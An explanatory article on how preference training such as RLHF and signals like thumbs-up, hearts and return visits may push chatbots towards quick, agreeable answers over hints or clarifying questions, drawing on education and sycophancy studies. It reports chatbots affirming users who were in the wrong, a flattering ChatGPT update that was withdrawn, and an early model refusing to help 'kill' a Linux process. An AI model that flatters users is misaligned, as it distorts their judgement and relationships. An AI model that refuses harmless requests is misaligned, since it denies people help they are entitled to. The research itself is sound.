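# How reinforcement learning from human feedback can optimise away friction, ambiguity and withheld answers

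## How preference training works and which behaviours are at stake

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People compare or rate a model's replies, a second model learns to predict those judgements, and further training makes replies with high predicted scores more common. The method became widely known with the release of ChatGPT at the end of 2022, and most leading chatbots have since been trained with some form of it. People usually judge a reply on the spot, before anyone can know whether it helped them. Some researchers therefore worry that the method favours quick, agreeable and complete answers over replies that require more effort from the user and help more in the long run.

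Suppose a student asks a chatbot to solve 3(x − 4) = 2x + 5. The chatbot could show every step to x = 17, ask what the student has tried so far, or give a hint, such as to expand the bracket first and then bring the x terms to one side. The reply that gets the thumbs-up may also be the one that best helps the student solve a similar equation in a test next week, without the chatbot. A student who knows the method and only wants to check a result loses nothing by seeing the full solution, and a student who is completely lost may get more from a worked example than from a question. But when the reply students approve of is not the one that helps them most, training based only on the thumbs-up cannot take the difference into account.

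### The stages of training

Training starts with pretraining, in which an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters until the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) well across an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. The resulting base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook by Lambert (2025), compares two models' responses to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base model Llama 3.1 405B gave George W. Bush's name, then continued with Jeb Bush, John McCain and assorted fragments of web-page text. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through the later stages of training, gave the name and the dates of Bush's two terms, then stopped.

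The next stage is supervised fine-tuning. Developers show the model prompts paired with good replies written by humans or other models, and the model learns to imitate the replies token by token. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose recipe became standard, needed only about 10,000 such examples. A developer who wanted a chatbot to give hints could write hints into these examples.

Then the developers collect preferences. The model produces two or more replies to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. According to Lambert, this works because people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. The person only compares the replies, so the one they pick may still be wrong. Some early interfaces also let raters mark how strongly they preferred a reply on an eight-point scale, but the developers reduced each mark to a win or loss before training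 on it. So when a rater prefers a full solution to a hint, the training data is the same whether they found the hint almost as good or useless.

Paid raters supply much of this data. Developers of chat products also collect explicit signals from their users, such as thumbs-up ratings and side-by-side choices. They can also infer implicit signals from behaviour, including when a user asks for a new reply, closes the tab or comes back the next day.

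People cannot rate every reply that training generates because human ratings are costly, slow and inconsistent (*Deep Learning for Physicists*, 2026). Developers therefore train a reward model on the comparisons. It is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model, altered to take a prompt and a reply and output a single number, which is higher for replies that raters would probably prefer.

In the last stage, the reward model takes the raters' place. The language model, now called the policy (a probability distribution over replies to each prompt), generates replies to a new batch of prompts. The reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy's parameters to make high-scoring replies more probable. A penalty keeps the policy close to an earlier version of itself, the reference policy, because the reward model only approximates what people like. Optimising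 too hard for its scores produces high-scoring replies that serve people badly.

In the standard set-up, as Lambert describes it, each prompt and its reply form a complete episode. The score covers the whole reply, and the reply does not affect which prompt comes next. The algebra student's next message and next week's test both fall outside the episode. A question such as "what have you tried?" helps only once the student answers it, and the episode ends before that. Developers can model longer conversations, but they normally collect preferences on the final reply alone.

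A training round is one cycle of collecting feedback, updating the reward and training the policy. Meta documented five rounds for Llama 2 in 2023, and Lambert reports that leading models now go through many.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, does not use a reward model. It trains the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, increasing the preferred reply's probability relative to the rejected one's, again measured against the reference policy. DPO is simpler to run than full reinforcement learning, and developers still use it widely, although Lambert reports that full reinforcement learning tends to perform slightly better. Raters' choices still drive the training, so if they picked the full solution over the hint, DPO favours the full solution too. The selection of pairs matters more, however, because ordinary DPO learns from a fixed set of replies,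 often written by earlier or different models. If no pair in that set contains a hint, the data contain no direct information about how raters judge hints.

### Friction, open ambiguity and withheld answers

Three kinds of behaviour are at risk if training favours ease. The first is friction, which is anything in a reply that requires effort from the user or makes them uncomfortable before they get what they asked for. For example, someone asks for a slogan for a new café, and the chatbot first points out that the planned prices will not cover the rent.

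Leaving ambiguity open means asking which meaning the user intends, offering several readings, or saying that the evidence is inconclusive. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who repeatedly asks for reassurance about a love interest's ambiguous signals. Replying "They're probably just busy" comforts the user and closes the question. A reply that left it open would say that the silence has several possible explanations and that the user can't tell which is right from the messages alone. Anderson and colleagues argue that repeating the comforting reply over weeks can put off an honest look at the situation, though they don't consider it wrong on any single occasion. Evaluating replies one at a time would never penalise this cumulative effect.

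A withheld answer is a solution the model could give but holds back so that the user tries first, as with the hint about the bracket. The categories overlap. For example, asking the student what they have tried both adds friction and withholds the answer.

Any of these behaviours is learning-oriented when it is meant to improve what the user can later do or understand alone. Plenty of friction has no such purpose, such as a chatbot asking three questions before converting miles to kilometres. The user's aim also matters, because a hint that suits someone who wants coaching would irritate someone who just wants the task done. Anderson and colleagues propose letting people choose between a concierge that does the task, a collaborator that thinks it through with them and a coach that challenges them, and letting them overrule the pushback.

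Withholding an answer so that the user tries first is different from a safety refusal, though the two are easy to confuse. A model refuses when the answer itself might do harm, and more effort from the user should not change that. The algebra solution harms nobody, and the student is supposed to reach it in the end. Models can also refuse harmless requests by mistake. Lambert reproduces an early chat model's reply to a user who wanted to "kill" a Linux process, meaning to stop a running program. The model declined to help harm "Linux processes or any other living being", though it did recommend documentation and a few tools. It held the instructions back because it misread the request as harmful, not to get the user to try first.

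Withholding an answer is different from plain unhelpfulness. A model that gives a vague hint because it cannot solve the equation has withheld nothing, and neither has one that hedges to stay out of trouble. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, says that unhelpfulness "is never trivially 'safe'" and that failing to help usually has a downside. It also says that helpfulness does not mean pleasing the user, and asks the model to weigh the user's immediate desires against their final goals and long-term flourishing, without paternalism. By that standard, a hint is justified only if it serves what the student is trying to achieve, as it would for a student who wants to pass a test on Friday but not for someone checking their answer key.

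A rater may see little difference between a hint, a mistaken refusal and an evasive reply, because all three lack the answer. This is a problem for training, since a single win or loss does not record why the answer is missing.

### A chain with four links

The claim that preference training optimises away learning-oriented behaviour breaks down into four smaller claims:

1. People rate ease above later benefit.
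2. The signals that developers collect record that preference.
3. Optimisation amplifies it.
4. Repeated training rounds entrench it.

Each link can fail. What is easy for users is often also good for them. Anderson and colleagues, severe critics of training for approval, accept immediate preference as a reasonable objective for summarising, coding and looking things up. They object only in matters such as relationships and hard decisions, where what people want to hear often differs from what serves them. Schoolwork could fall into either group, since a student who has chosen to practise may well prefer a hint to the answer.

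Even if students do prefer the full solution, the data may not show it, because the person rating a reply is often a paid worker with written guidelines rather than a student. Those guidelines could tell raters to reward good teaching, but Lambert lists as an open question whether professional raters follow their instructions or their own values. He also mentions a question raised by the RLHF researcher John Schulman about whether the person who wrote the prompt should judge the replies, given the danger of sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement). In data from live products, the student is the rater. Anderson and colleagues think commercial incentives also favour full solutions, since usage-based pricing and retention targets reward fast interactions with little friction.

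The penalty for leaving the reference policy limits how much training can amplify a small bias, and other rewards may outweigh that bias. The nearest evidence of amplification concerns sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) cites earlier studies in which some types of sycophantic behaviour grew stronger after RLHF, possibly because preference signals favour agreeable replies. These studies only partly support the link, because the finding covers only some types of sycophancy and agreeing with a user's opinion is different from handing over a solution.

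Preference training has also added friction, because the behaviours it amplifies depend on what developers put into the reward. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, lists common RLHF failures with their likely causes, including sycophancy when the preference data reward agreement and excessive refusals when the reward for safety dominates.

The over-cautious chatbots of 2023 are also relevant to whether trained habits become entrenched. Lambert attributes their refusals to training methods combined with developers' data guidelines, and to deployment settings such as the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. He notes that such refusals became less prominent as the industry settled on a narrower set of harms. The habit therefore faded once developers changed course, though training may have been only part of the cause. It was also easy to spot,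 and observers described many releases as having "too much RLHF". When a chatbot gives a student a correct and complete solution instead of a hint, the missing hint is much harder to notice, and the student has little reason to complain.

### Human ratings among other rewards

The chain also assumes that human ratings carry significant weight in training, but they are now one of several training signals. OpenAI uses many rewards at once in reinforcement learning. Those listed in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which the company published after withdrawing a ChatGPT update that flattered users, include whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with the company's written specification, and whether users like them. The relative weights of these rewards shape the model's behaviour.

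Checkable tasks have become a large part of the training mix. In mathematics and programming, a program can compare the final answer with a known solution or run the code against tests, without human judgement. Bista considers this move from preference to verifiable outcomes central to the reasoning models of 2024 to 2026. The move does not necessarily help the algebra student. A checker that tests for x = 17 gives full marks to the worked solution and none to the hint or the question, so a reward for correctness could strengthen the habit of answering outright even if no rater had preferred it. The effect depends largely on whether habits from solving problems carry over to conversations with learners.

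Written principles could instead favour friction, ambiguity and withheld answers. Anthropic uses its constitution in training, and Fortune (2026) reports that the model critiques and revises its own replies against those principles, which reduces reliance on human feedback. AI judges can also replace people in choosing between two replies, or grade a reply against a list of criteria written for that prompt. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and an AI judgement less than a cent. He describes the trade-off as one between noise and bias. Human judgements vary widely around a real preference, while an AI judge is consistent but passes any bias it has into the whole dataset. A list of criteria would reward hints if it included "lets the student attempt the next step", but penalise them if it included "states the final answer".

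Developers still use human preferences, however. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a model from July of that year, describes post-training that aims at the values in the constitution. It also reports that crowd workers help improve the company's models through preference selection, among other tasks. Lambert finds that leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. The exact balance between human and AI preferences in the newest models is unknown, he writes. This makes it hard to tell from published recipes alone how much of any chatbot's readiness to answer comes from the people who rated it.

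## The gap between what people rate highly and what helps them learn

The argument starts from the claim that people rate ease above later benefit. Testing this requires measuring both how much people liked a particular kind of help and how well it served them afterwards. Few studies measure both, and benefit is easy to measure badly. The most direct way to measure learning is to test people without the help. Many researchers instead ask people how much they feel they learned, or measure effort, such as how much people wrote. Neither substitute is reliable on its own. For example, someone can write three careful paragraphs to a chatbot and remember nothing of the exchange a week later.

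### Why good practice can feel like bad practice

In 1994 the psychologist Robert Bjork introduced the term "desirable difficulties" for conditions that slow learners down or cause more mistakes during practice, but improve what they remember and can apply later. Examples are spreading practice over several days, mixing different types of problem, and trying to recall a fact instead of rereading it. Bjork distinguished performance, which is visible during practice, from learning, which becomes visible only later. A difficulty is desirable only if the learner can overcome it. For example, a student who has never seen a bracket in an equation gains little from struggling alone with 3(x − 4) = 2x + 5.

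Roediger and Karpicke (2006), in *Test-Enhanced Learning*, had students learn a short prose passage. Some read it in four study periods. Others read it in one period and spent the other three trying to recall it. Five minutes later, the students who had only read the passage recalled 83% of it, and those who had tested themselves recalled 71%. After a week, the readers recalled 40% and the self-testers 61%. The readers had also been more confident that they would remember the passage. A rating collected at the end of practice or a test on the same day would therefore have favoured rereading.

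Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Actual Learning Versus Feeling of Learning*, found a similar split in the classroom. They randomly assigned 149 introductory physics students at Harvard to two versions of a class. In the lecture version, an experienced instructor explained the material and worked through problems while the students followed on handouts. In the active version, students with the same handouts tried the problems in small groups before the instructor explained the solutions. The groups swapped for a second topic. After each class, the students rated how much they felt they had learned, then took a test. They scored 0.46 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread) higher after the active class than after the lecture, but rated their learning 0.56 standard deviations lower.

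Deslauriers and colleagues think the students took the extra effort as a sign that they were learning badly, while the lecturer's fluency made the physics seem easier than it was. They warned that judging teaching by students' impressions could end up promoting worse teaching. Training chatbots on thumbs-up ratings raises a similar worry.

Other classroom studies only partly support this. Allen and Baughman (2016), in *Active Learning in Research Methods Classes Is Associated with Higher Knowledge*, randomly assigned tutorial groups either to take part in an experiment and analyse their own data or to hear about the experiment and analyse ready-made data. Among the 39 students who completed the questionnaire afterwards, the hands-on workshop was associated with higher knowledge and confidence, but not higher satisfaction. In the survey reported in *Instructor facilitation mediates students'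 negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, 77% of students in classes with little group activity felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 67.5% in classes with a lot of it. Other differences between the classes could explain part of this association.

Medical students showed the opposite pattern. In *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, a randomised crossover trial, they felt they had learned more from interactive sessions than from lectures. The researchers suggest that people who already have a degree and a year of medical school may be better at judging their own learning. A chatbot's raters include both beginners and experienced learners, and if the researchers are right, the experienced learners' ratings would favour ease less.

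### Answers, hints and tests without the chatbot

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) compared a chatbot that gives answers with one that gives hints. The trial involved nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes at a large high school in Turkey. It covered roughly 15% of the term's mathematics in four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. In each session, students practised and then took an exam without help. The control group practised with textbooks and notes. A second group used GPT Base, a GPT-4 interface much like ordinary ChatGPT. The third used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but gave hints instead of answers and, according to Knowledge at Wharton, incorporated input from teachers.

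KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* reports that students using the chatbot GPT Base solved 48% more practice problems correctly than the control group, and students using another chatbot, GPT Tutor, solved 127% more. But on the exam, the GPT Base group scored 17% below the control group, and the GPT Tutor group scored about the same as the control group. Bastani and colleagues concluded that students had used GPT Base as a "crutch".

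Withholding the answer thus prevented the harm, but it did not make students better at mathematics than practising alone did. GPT Tutor also had the correct solutions and a list of common mistakes from the teachers, while GPT Base had to solve the problems itself and often got them wrong. Some of the harm may therefore have come from wrong answers rather than from giving students the answers.

The students judged their own learning poorly. In surveys, those who had used GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those who had used GPT Tutor thought they had done better on the exam than they had. The trial shows that students can fail to notice a harm, but because each student used only one of the chatbots, it does not show that they would have rated the hints below the answers.

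Adults who pick up a new skill at work can also learn less when they use AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 developers who wrote Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations concurrently. The developers were told to finish two programming tasks as fast as possible, with a limit of 35 minutes. Half could use an assistant based on GPT-4o that would write the whole solution if asked. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI.

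The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on average, out of 27. Shen and Tamkin call this a 17% difference, though 4.15 out of 27 is closer to 15%. Either way, the gap is large, at 0.74 standard deviations. The assistant did not make people significantly faster on average, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing their questions to it. The gap was widest on debugging questions, which makes sense because developers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them themselves.

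Unlike the Harvard students, these developers judged their learning roughly correctly. Those without AI reported having learned more, and both groups reported high enjoyment. Timing may explain the difference. Shen and Tamkin surveyed people after the quiz, when they had just found out how much they could answer, whereas Deslauriers and colleagues asked students before the test how much they felt they had learned.

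The average also hides large differences between people who had the same assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the participants by how they had used it:

| Use of the assistant | Participants | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
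| Repeatedly had it check or fix their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only conceptual questions | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

These groups are tiny, and the participants chose their own approach, so the more able or more curious developers may have asked better questions. Still, the people who delegated everything saved only a few minutes compared with those who stopped to understand the code. The assistant never withheld anything, so any friction came from the users, who decided how much of the thinking to do.

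The behaviour of participants in Shen and Tamkin's study is mixed evidence about what people want. They asked for explanations most often, in 79 queries against 51 for code, even though everyone was in a hurry. But in an early pilot, 35% of those told to work without AI used it anyway, and 25% still did in the next pilot, after stricter warnings. Crowd workers are paid for finishing tasks, and someone facing a deadline at work has much the same incentive.

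Anderson and colleagues also include coding among the tasks for which they accept immediate preference as a reasonable training target. That seems right for a developer who needs a script once but wrong for a junior developer who will have to find the bugs in that code next month, though both may send the chatbot the same request.

### Agreement and disagreement

A hint requires effort from the user, while disagreement is mostly uncomfortable. The evidence that people give lower ratings to disagreement is stronger than the evidence that they do so for hints, but the benefit of disagreement is harder to establish.

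Lee's Korean article *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (2026) describes an experiment by the psychologists Hall and Hart, published in *Computers in Human Behavior* in October 2026. Each of the 438 participants picked a relationship problem they cared about and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One validated the participant's view, one challenged it, and one was a popular model with its default behaviour. People liked the validating chatbot more, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. People who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more, wrote longer messages and developed their thoughts in more depth.

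Hall and Hart treat the longer, more developed messages as a sign of cognitive engagement, meaning the effort someone puts into reasoning about a problem, and participants estimated their own learning. Neither the messages nor these estimates show that anyone understood their relationship better or handled it better a month later. A person might write more just because a chatbot has contradicted them and they want to defend themselves.

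The Harvard students preferred the lecture and wrongly believed that it taught them more. In Hall and Hart's experiment, each person used only one chatbot. People given the challenging chatbot rated their own learning higher than people given the validating one did, but they found their chatbot less appealing. Explaining the benefits of friction might change the Harvard students' ratings, but it might do less for people who already feel that they are learning and want something else from the conversation.

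The default and validating chatbots had similar effects on liking, enjoyment and engagement. Lee concludes that AI became agreeable through the accumulated choices of people who want agreement. The experiment is consistent with that, but it compared finished chatbots and did not trace how their behaviour developed.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied affirmation in personal conflicts on a larger scale. They found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often, on average, than human advice-givers did. They also gave the models 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers had asked whether they were in the wrong and been told by the community that they were. The models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. One writer had left rubbish in a park that had no bins. In an interview for Daniel (2026), in *AI affirms our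 own viewpoints and harms willingness to resolve conflict*, Cheng recalled a model telling the writer, in effect, that they had done their best.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two of them, people imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the forum, in which the community had again sided against them, and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised their actions. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past in an eight-round chat with an affirming or a disapproving version of GPT-4o.

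Participants who received affirmation rated themselves as more in the right, by 43% and 62% in the imagined disputes and 25% in the real ones. They were less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 21% and 28% in the imagined disputes and 10% in the real ones. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those who had received affirmation apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received criticism. Yet participants rated the affirming replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the live chats, those who received affirmation trusted the chatbot more and were 13% more likely to say they would return to it.

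People clearly rated affirmation higher, but the alternative was harsh. In the preprint of the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) give the instructions for the live chats. Whatever the user had done, one version of the chatbot treated their actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Someone who had behaved well could spend eight rounds with a chatbot that disapproved of them, and it would be odd if they rated it highly. A friend who listened and then mentioned the other person's side would be a fairer comparison. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge the lack of a neutral baseline, and explain that people often read "neutral" replies as quiet agreement.

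Whether people benefit from being more willing to apologise is also partly a matter of judgement. In the imagined disputes, the forum's verdict gives some reason to think an apology was due. But nobody had judged the real conflicts, so the chatbot may have corrected some people and talked others into taking blame they did not deserve.

A developer who looks only at how people rate replies can also wrongly predict which they will choose. Penn State's *Q&A* (2026) describes research in which people rated empathetic messages from AI above messages from humans and felt more heard, but still preferred to receive empathy from a human.

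### When giving the answer teaches more

This does not mean that a chatbot should withhold answers by default, because some of the best-supported findings in educational psychology favour showing people the solution. In *The Use of Worked Examples as a Substitute for Problem Solving in Learning Algebra*, Sweller and Cooper (1985) gave some students algebra problems to solve and gave others worked solutions to study between problems. The students with worked examples finished the practice faster, then solved similar problems more quickly and with fewer mistakes, although the advantage did not extend to problems of a different kind.

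Sweller's explanation is based on the limits of working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep in mind at once. A beginner with no method searches for one by trial and error, which uses up the attention they need to notice how the problem works. A worked example removes the need to search, so the full solution to 3(x − 4) = 2x + 5 may be the better lesson for a student who has just met equations with brackets, and it would deserve a thumbs-up.

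The advantage shrinks as people improve, and can become a disadvantage. Kalyuga, Ayres and colleagues (2003) named this *The Expertise Reversal Effect*. Someone who already has a method has to read an explanation they don't need and fit it to what they know, when they could be practising. A reply that helps a student at first can therefore hold them back a few months later. Studies of AI in education do not yet show this clearly. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found slightly larger gains for problem-solving tasks than for acquiring knowledge. That would fit expertise reversal, but the difference was not statistically significant.

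In *Exploring the Assistance Dilemma in Experiments with Cognitive Tutors*, Koedinger and Aleven (2007) used the term "assistance dilemma" for the problem of deciding when a teaching program should give information and when it should withhold it. Cognitive tutors are programs that check each step of a student's work and offer hints on request, usually ending with the answer. Too much help leaves the student nothing to do, and too little leaves them stuck or practising mistakes. Research on desirable difficulties favours withholding information, while research on worked examples favours giving it. Koedinger and Aleven argued that the field had no theory precise enough to predict the right balance for a given student and task. Rewarding a model for giving hints regardless of the student and task would therefore be as crude as rewarding it for always giving answers.

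AI-written worked solutions can help people learn. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* compares help from ChatGPT, help from human tutors and no help, with 274 participants across four areas of mathematics. People who received worked solutions from ChatGPT gained 17%, against 1.85% for people with no help. Their gains were also slightly larger than those from human-written help, but the difference was not statistically significant. The results probably differ from those of the Turkish trial partly because of how much control students had. GPT Base let students ask, however they liked, for the answer to the problem they were meant to be practising, while a prepared explanation appears at a set point in a lesson.

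An AI tutor can be both effective and popular. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 194 physics students at Harvard. Each student learned one topic in an active class and another at home with an AI tutor. The tutor had instructions to go one step at a time and not give away the full solution, and it had correct solutions to draw on. The median learning gain was more than twice as large with the tutor, and students took less time. They also felt more engaged and more motivated.

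The students took the test soon after the lesson, so the trial doesn't show how much they retained. It also compared the tutor with a class, not with a chatbot that gives answers on demand, and students may have enjoyed working at their own pace more than they minded the missing answers. Still, the trial shows that people don't always dislike a tutor that makes them think. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* draws a similar lesson from an AI mentoring scheme for disadvantaged students, which barred the AI from substituting its own answers for the student's work and helped students manage their own learning. It concludes that the design around the model may matter more than the model.

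### Whether an adult is entitled to the answer

Even if hints teach more in most cases, an adult who asks for an answer might still be entitled to it. The user knows whether the equation is homework or a step in pricing a new kitchen, information the chatbot often lacks. Working through hints also takes the user's own time, and if they would rather finish early than get better at algebra, it is hard to see what authority a software company has to overrule them.

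Anderson and colleagues find credible the objection that training for long-term well-being could make assistants intrusive or moralising, and they cite research on reactance, the tendency to resist guidance that feels like a threat to one's freedom. They want users to be able to choose the coaching role and overrule it, and they want the model to explain its pushback by referring to the user's stated goals. They see respect for autonomy as more than doing what the user says, because a person can stay in charge of a decision while someone questions it. They also admit that making the mode optional does not remove all paternalism, since defaults and labels steer people too.

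People may also endorse friction once they have had time to reflect. Many pay a trainer to push them through exercises they would otherwise skip. In later work on the Harvard course, Deslauriers and colleagues explained early in the term why active classes can feel less effective than they are, and most students reported at the end that they had come to view such classes more favourably. TechRadar's *I find it sycophantic but it gives me dopamine hits* quotes chatbot users who enjoyed validation at first but later found it hollow. One turned down the encouragement in the settings, and another lost faith in the chatbot when she pasted in a conversation with her boss and it mistakenly took the boss's side.

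These are anecdotes, but they suggest that some people approve of flattery only while they mistake it for an honest opinion. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues often described the affirming chatbot as "objective" or "fair". Cheng and colleagues suggest that preferences might shift if people could recognise the sycophancy. Their own results give some reason to doubt this, because telling participants that a reply came from an AI lowered their trust in it, but the reply influenced them just as much.

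People may not always prefer friction on reflection, either. In Hall and Hart's experiment, people who had talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more than those who had talked to the validating one, but they were less keen to use their chatbot again. Perhaps they wanted company then and would welcome advice another time. Calling that preference a mistake requires a view about what people should want from a conversation about their love life, and that view can't be derived from test scores. The case for withholding answers is stronger in schools, where teachers already expect students to attempt exercises before seeing the solutions, and most students are minors.

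The hardest cases are those in which one person wants both things at different times. A student switches on a hints-only mode on Sunday, then demands the full answer at midnight on Thursday. Under the proposal by Anderson and colleagues, the student can override the mode and get the answer, but the developer must still decide how to treat the override in the training data. If the developer records it as a mark against the hint, training will favour full answers, despite the student's earlier choice to receive only hints.

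### Where ratings and benefit part ways

The timing of a rating matters most. People who rate help before they have had to manage without it judge how smoothly the session went, and the smoother practice method often teaches less. Taking a test first can make the rating more accurate, as it may have for the developers learning Trio, but the Turkish students misjudged their results even after an exam.

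How highly people rate a reply can differ from how much it helps them only when they need to do something themselves later, such as sit an exam, find a bug or repair a friendship. Even then, the two may agree if the person is a beginner who learns most from a worked example, or if the tutor keeps the effort short enough for the person to see progress before the session ends.

Better information can correct some misleading ratings. If people mistake effort for failure, a teacher can explain the difference, and a developer can ask raters which reply would leave the student better prepared instead of which one they like. In personal disputes, the useful reply may criticise the person rating it. That person might recognise its value and still mark it down, so a better question may not be enough.

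A thumbs-up button under a reply prompts students to rate a hint before they have tried using it. A student who has just read "expand the bracket first" can see only that the answer is missing. Ten minutes later, after reaching x = 17 alone, the same student might rate the hint differently.

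## What user reactions record, and what happened when chatbots were trained on them

A developer can turn users' reactions to a chatbot, from a thumbs-up to a return visit the next day, into a reward for training, or use them to decide which finished model to release. In an A/B test, randomly chosen users get a new version while others keep the old one, and the company compares how the two groups behave. A company that always releases the winner is selecting for user reactions, even if it never used them as a reward.

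Researchers at Meta have described both practices in detail. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training Meta AI, the company's general assistant, on heart reactions. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) covers fifteen successive versions of a model that plays AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger.

### What each signal records

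| Signal | Who gives it, and when | How often | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | A user who chooses to click, often once a concrete answer has arrived | Only when the user bothers | How the user would have rated a different reply |
| Heart | A user who holds a finger on a message and picks the emoji, often as a goodbye | About 1 message in 1,000 on Meta AI | Whether the reply was correct |
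| Side-by-side choice | A user or paid rater who reads two replies to the same message | Whenever the developer asks for one | Why the reply won, and how well it worked later |
| Continuing the conversation | Every user, without meaning to, within minutes | After every reply | Whether the user was interested, confused or correcting a mistake |
| Return visit | Every user, a day or several weeks later | Once per day, week or month | Which reply brought the user back, and what they can now do alone |

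Thumbs and hearts are voluntary, so most replies get neither, and silence is hard to interpret. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) gives the example of a user who is satisfied with a reply but doesn't copy it. Some kinds of reply also attract more reactions than others, regardless of quality. Han and colleagues labelled every reply by whether it had a heart, so a correct solution that a student reads and closes without reacting gets the same label as a useless one.

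A heart also rates one reply without comparing it to another. If a student puts one on a full solution, it doesn't show whether the student would have preferred a hint. To test how much this matters, Han and colleagues took a public set of side-by-side comparisons, discarded one reply from each pair, and trained a reward model on the rest. It was only 3% less accurate at predicting preferences than a model trained on the full pairs. But the labels still came from people who had seen both replies, so the test probably understates how much accuracy would be lost with real hearts.

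People also disagree when they choose between replies side by side. Nie and colleagues asked three annotators to judge which of two replies was more engaging. Reward models trained on these judgements predicted a single annotator's choice about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, accuracy rose to just over 70%. A reward model trained on data up to September 2024 performed at or barely above chance in predicting the choices annotators made in live chats over the next three months.

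Users' follow-up messages are another source of feedback, for example when they say that the chatbot misunderstood them. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, extracted such remarks from two large collections of chat logs. Training on the content of the remarks, not just on whether they were positive or negative, improved performance on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

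Return visits come closest to measuring lasting value, but developers can rarely trace them to a particular reply. Han and colleagues counted users as retained if they were active between 8 and 14 days after their first day. After adjusting for how much people used the chatbot on the first day, they found that an increase of ten percentage points in the share of first-day replies with a heart went with 8% higher odds of being retained. The same increase went with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down. People who like a chatbot from the start probably send more hearts and also come back more, so the link doesn't show that earning more hearts makes anyone return.

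### Why a question can lose a thumbs-up and lengthen a chat

Suppose the algebra student writes "I don't get this one" under the equation 3(x − 4) = 2x + 5, and the chatbot asks whether the problem is the bracket or the step after it. The student answers, gets an explanation that fits, and gives it a thumbs-up. That rating is recorded only for the explanation, even though the chatbot's question made the explanation better.

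Nie and colleagues observed this pattern in their data. Users often gave no thumbs-up to early clarifying replies and reacted instead to the later concrete answer. Reward models trained on thumbs therefore favoured wordy replies over clarifying questions. This is the most direct evidence from a live product that user feedback can penalise replies that leave ambiguity open, although Nie and colleagues do not report the size of the effect.

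Rewarding continuation creates the opposite incentive. Nie and colleagues counted a conversation as continued if the user wrote again within ten minutes. A reward for this could favour a question over "x = 17", because only the question gives the student a reason to write back. It would also favour a needless question, or a wrong answer that the student has to correct. And it could penalise a good hint, because if the student then spends fifteen minutes solving the equation alone on paper, the hint counts as a failure.

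Engagement therefore does not always favour the quick answer. Rewarding thumbs-up ratings and rewarding long conversations could push the same model in opposite directions on whether to ask questions, and neither would measure whether the student learned to expand a bracket.

However, the signals can agree when whole models are compared. In a small study, Nie and colleagues found that predicted thumbs-up and predicted continuation ranked successive versions much as the annotators' preferences did. Most replies contain no clarifying question, so averaging over all conversations could easily hide a disagreement between the signals about such questions.

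Nie and colleagues concluded that these signals were unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning. Besides the problem with clarifying questions, people tended to give thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where phrases such as "have a good night" are common, and a model trained on this data could learn to flatter. The share of positive reactions also varied by type of conversation, such as romantic role-play or image requests, so a reward model could score well by recognising the type instead of judging the reply. The team kept trained annotators' comparisons as its main reward and used predicted thumbs and continuation only as extra scores when picking good replies for the model to imitate.

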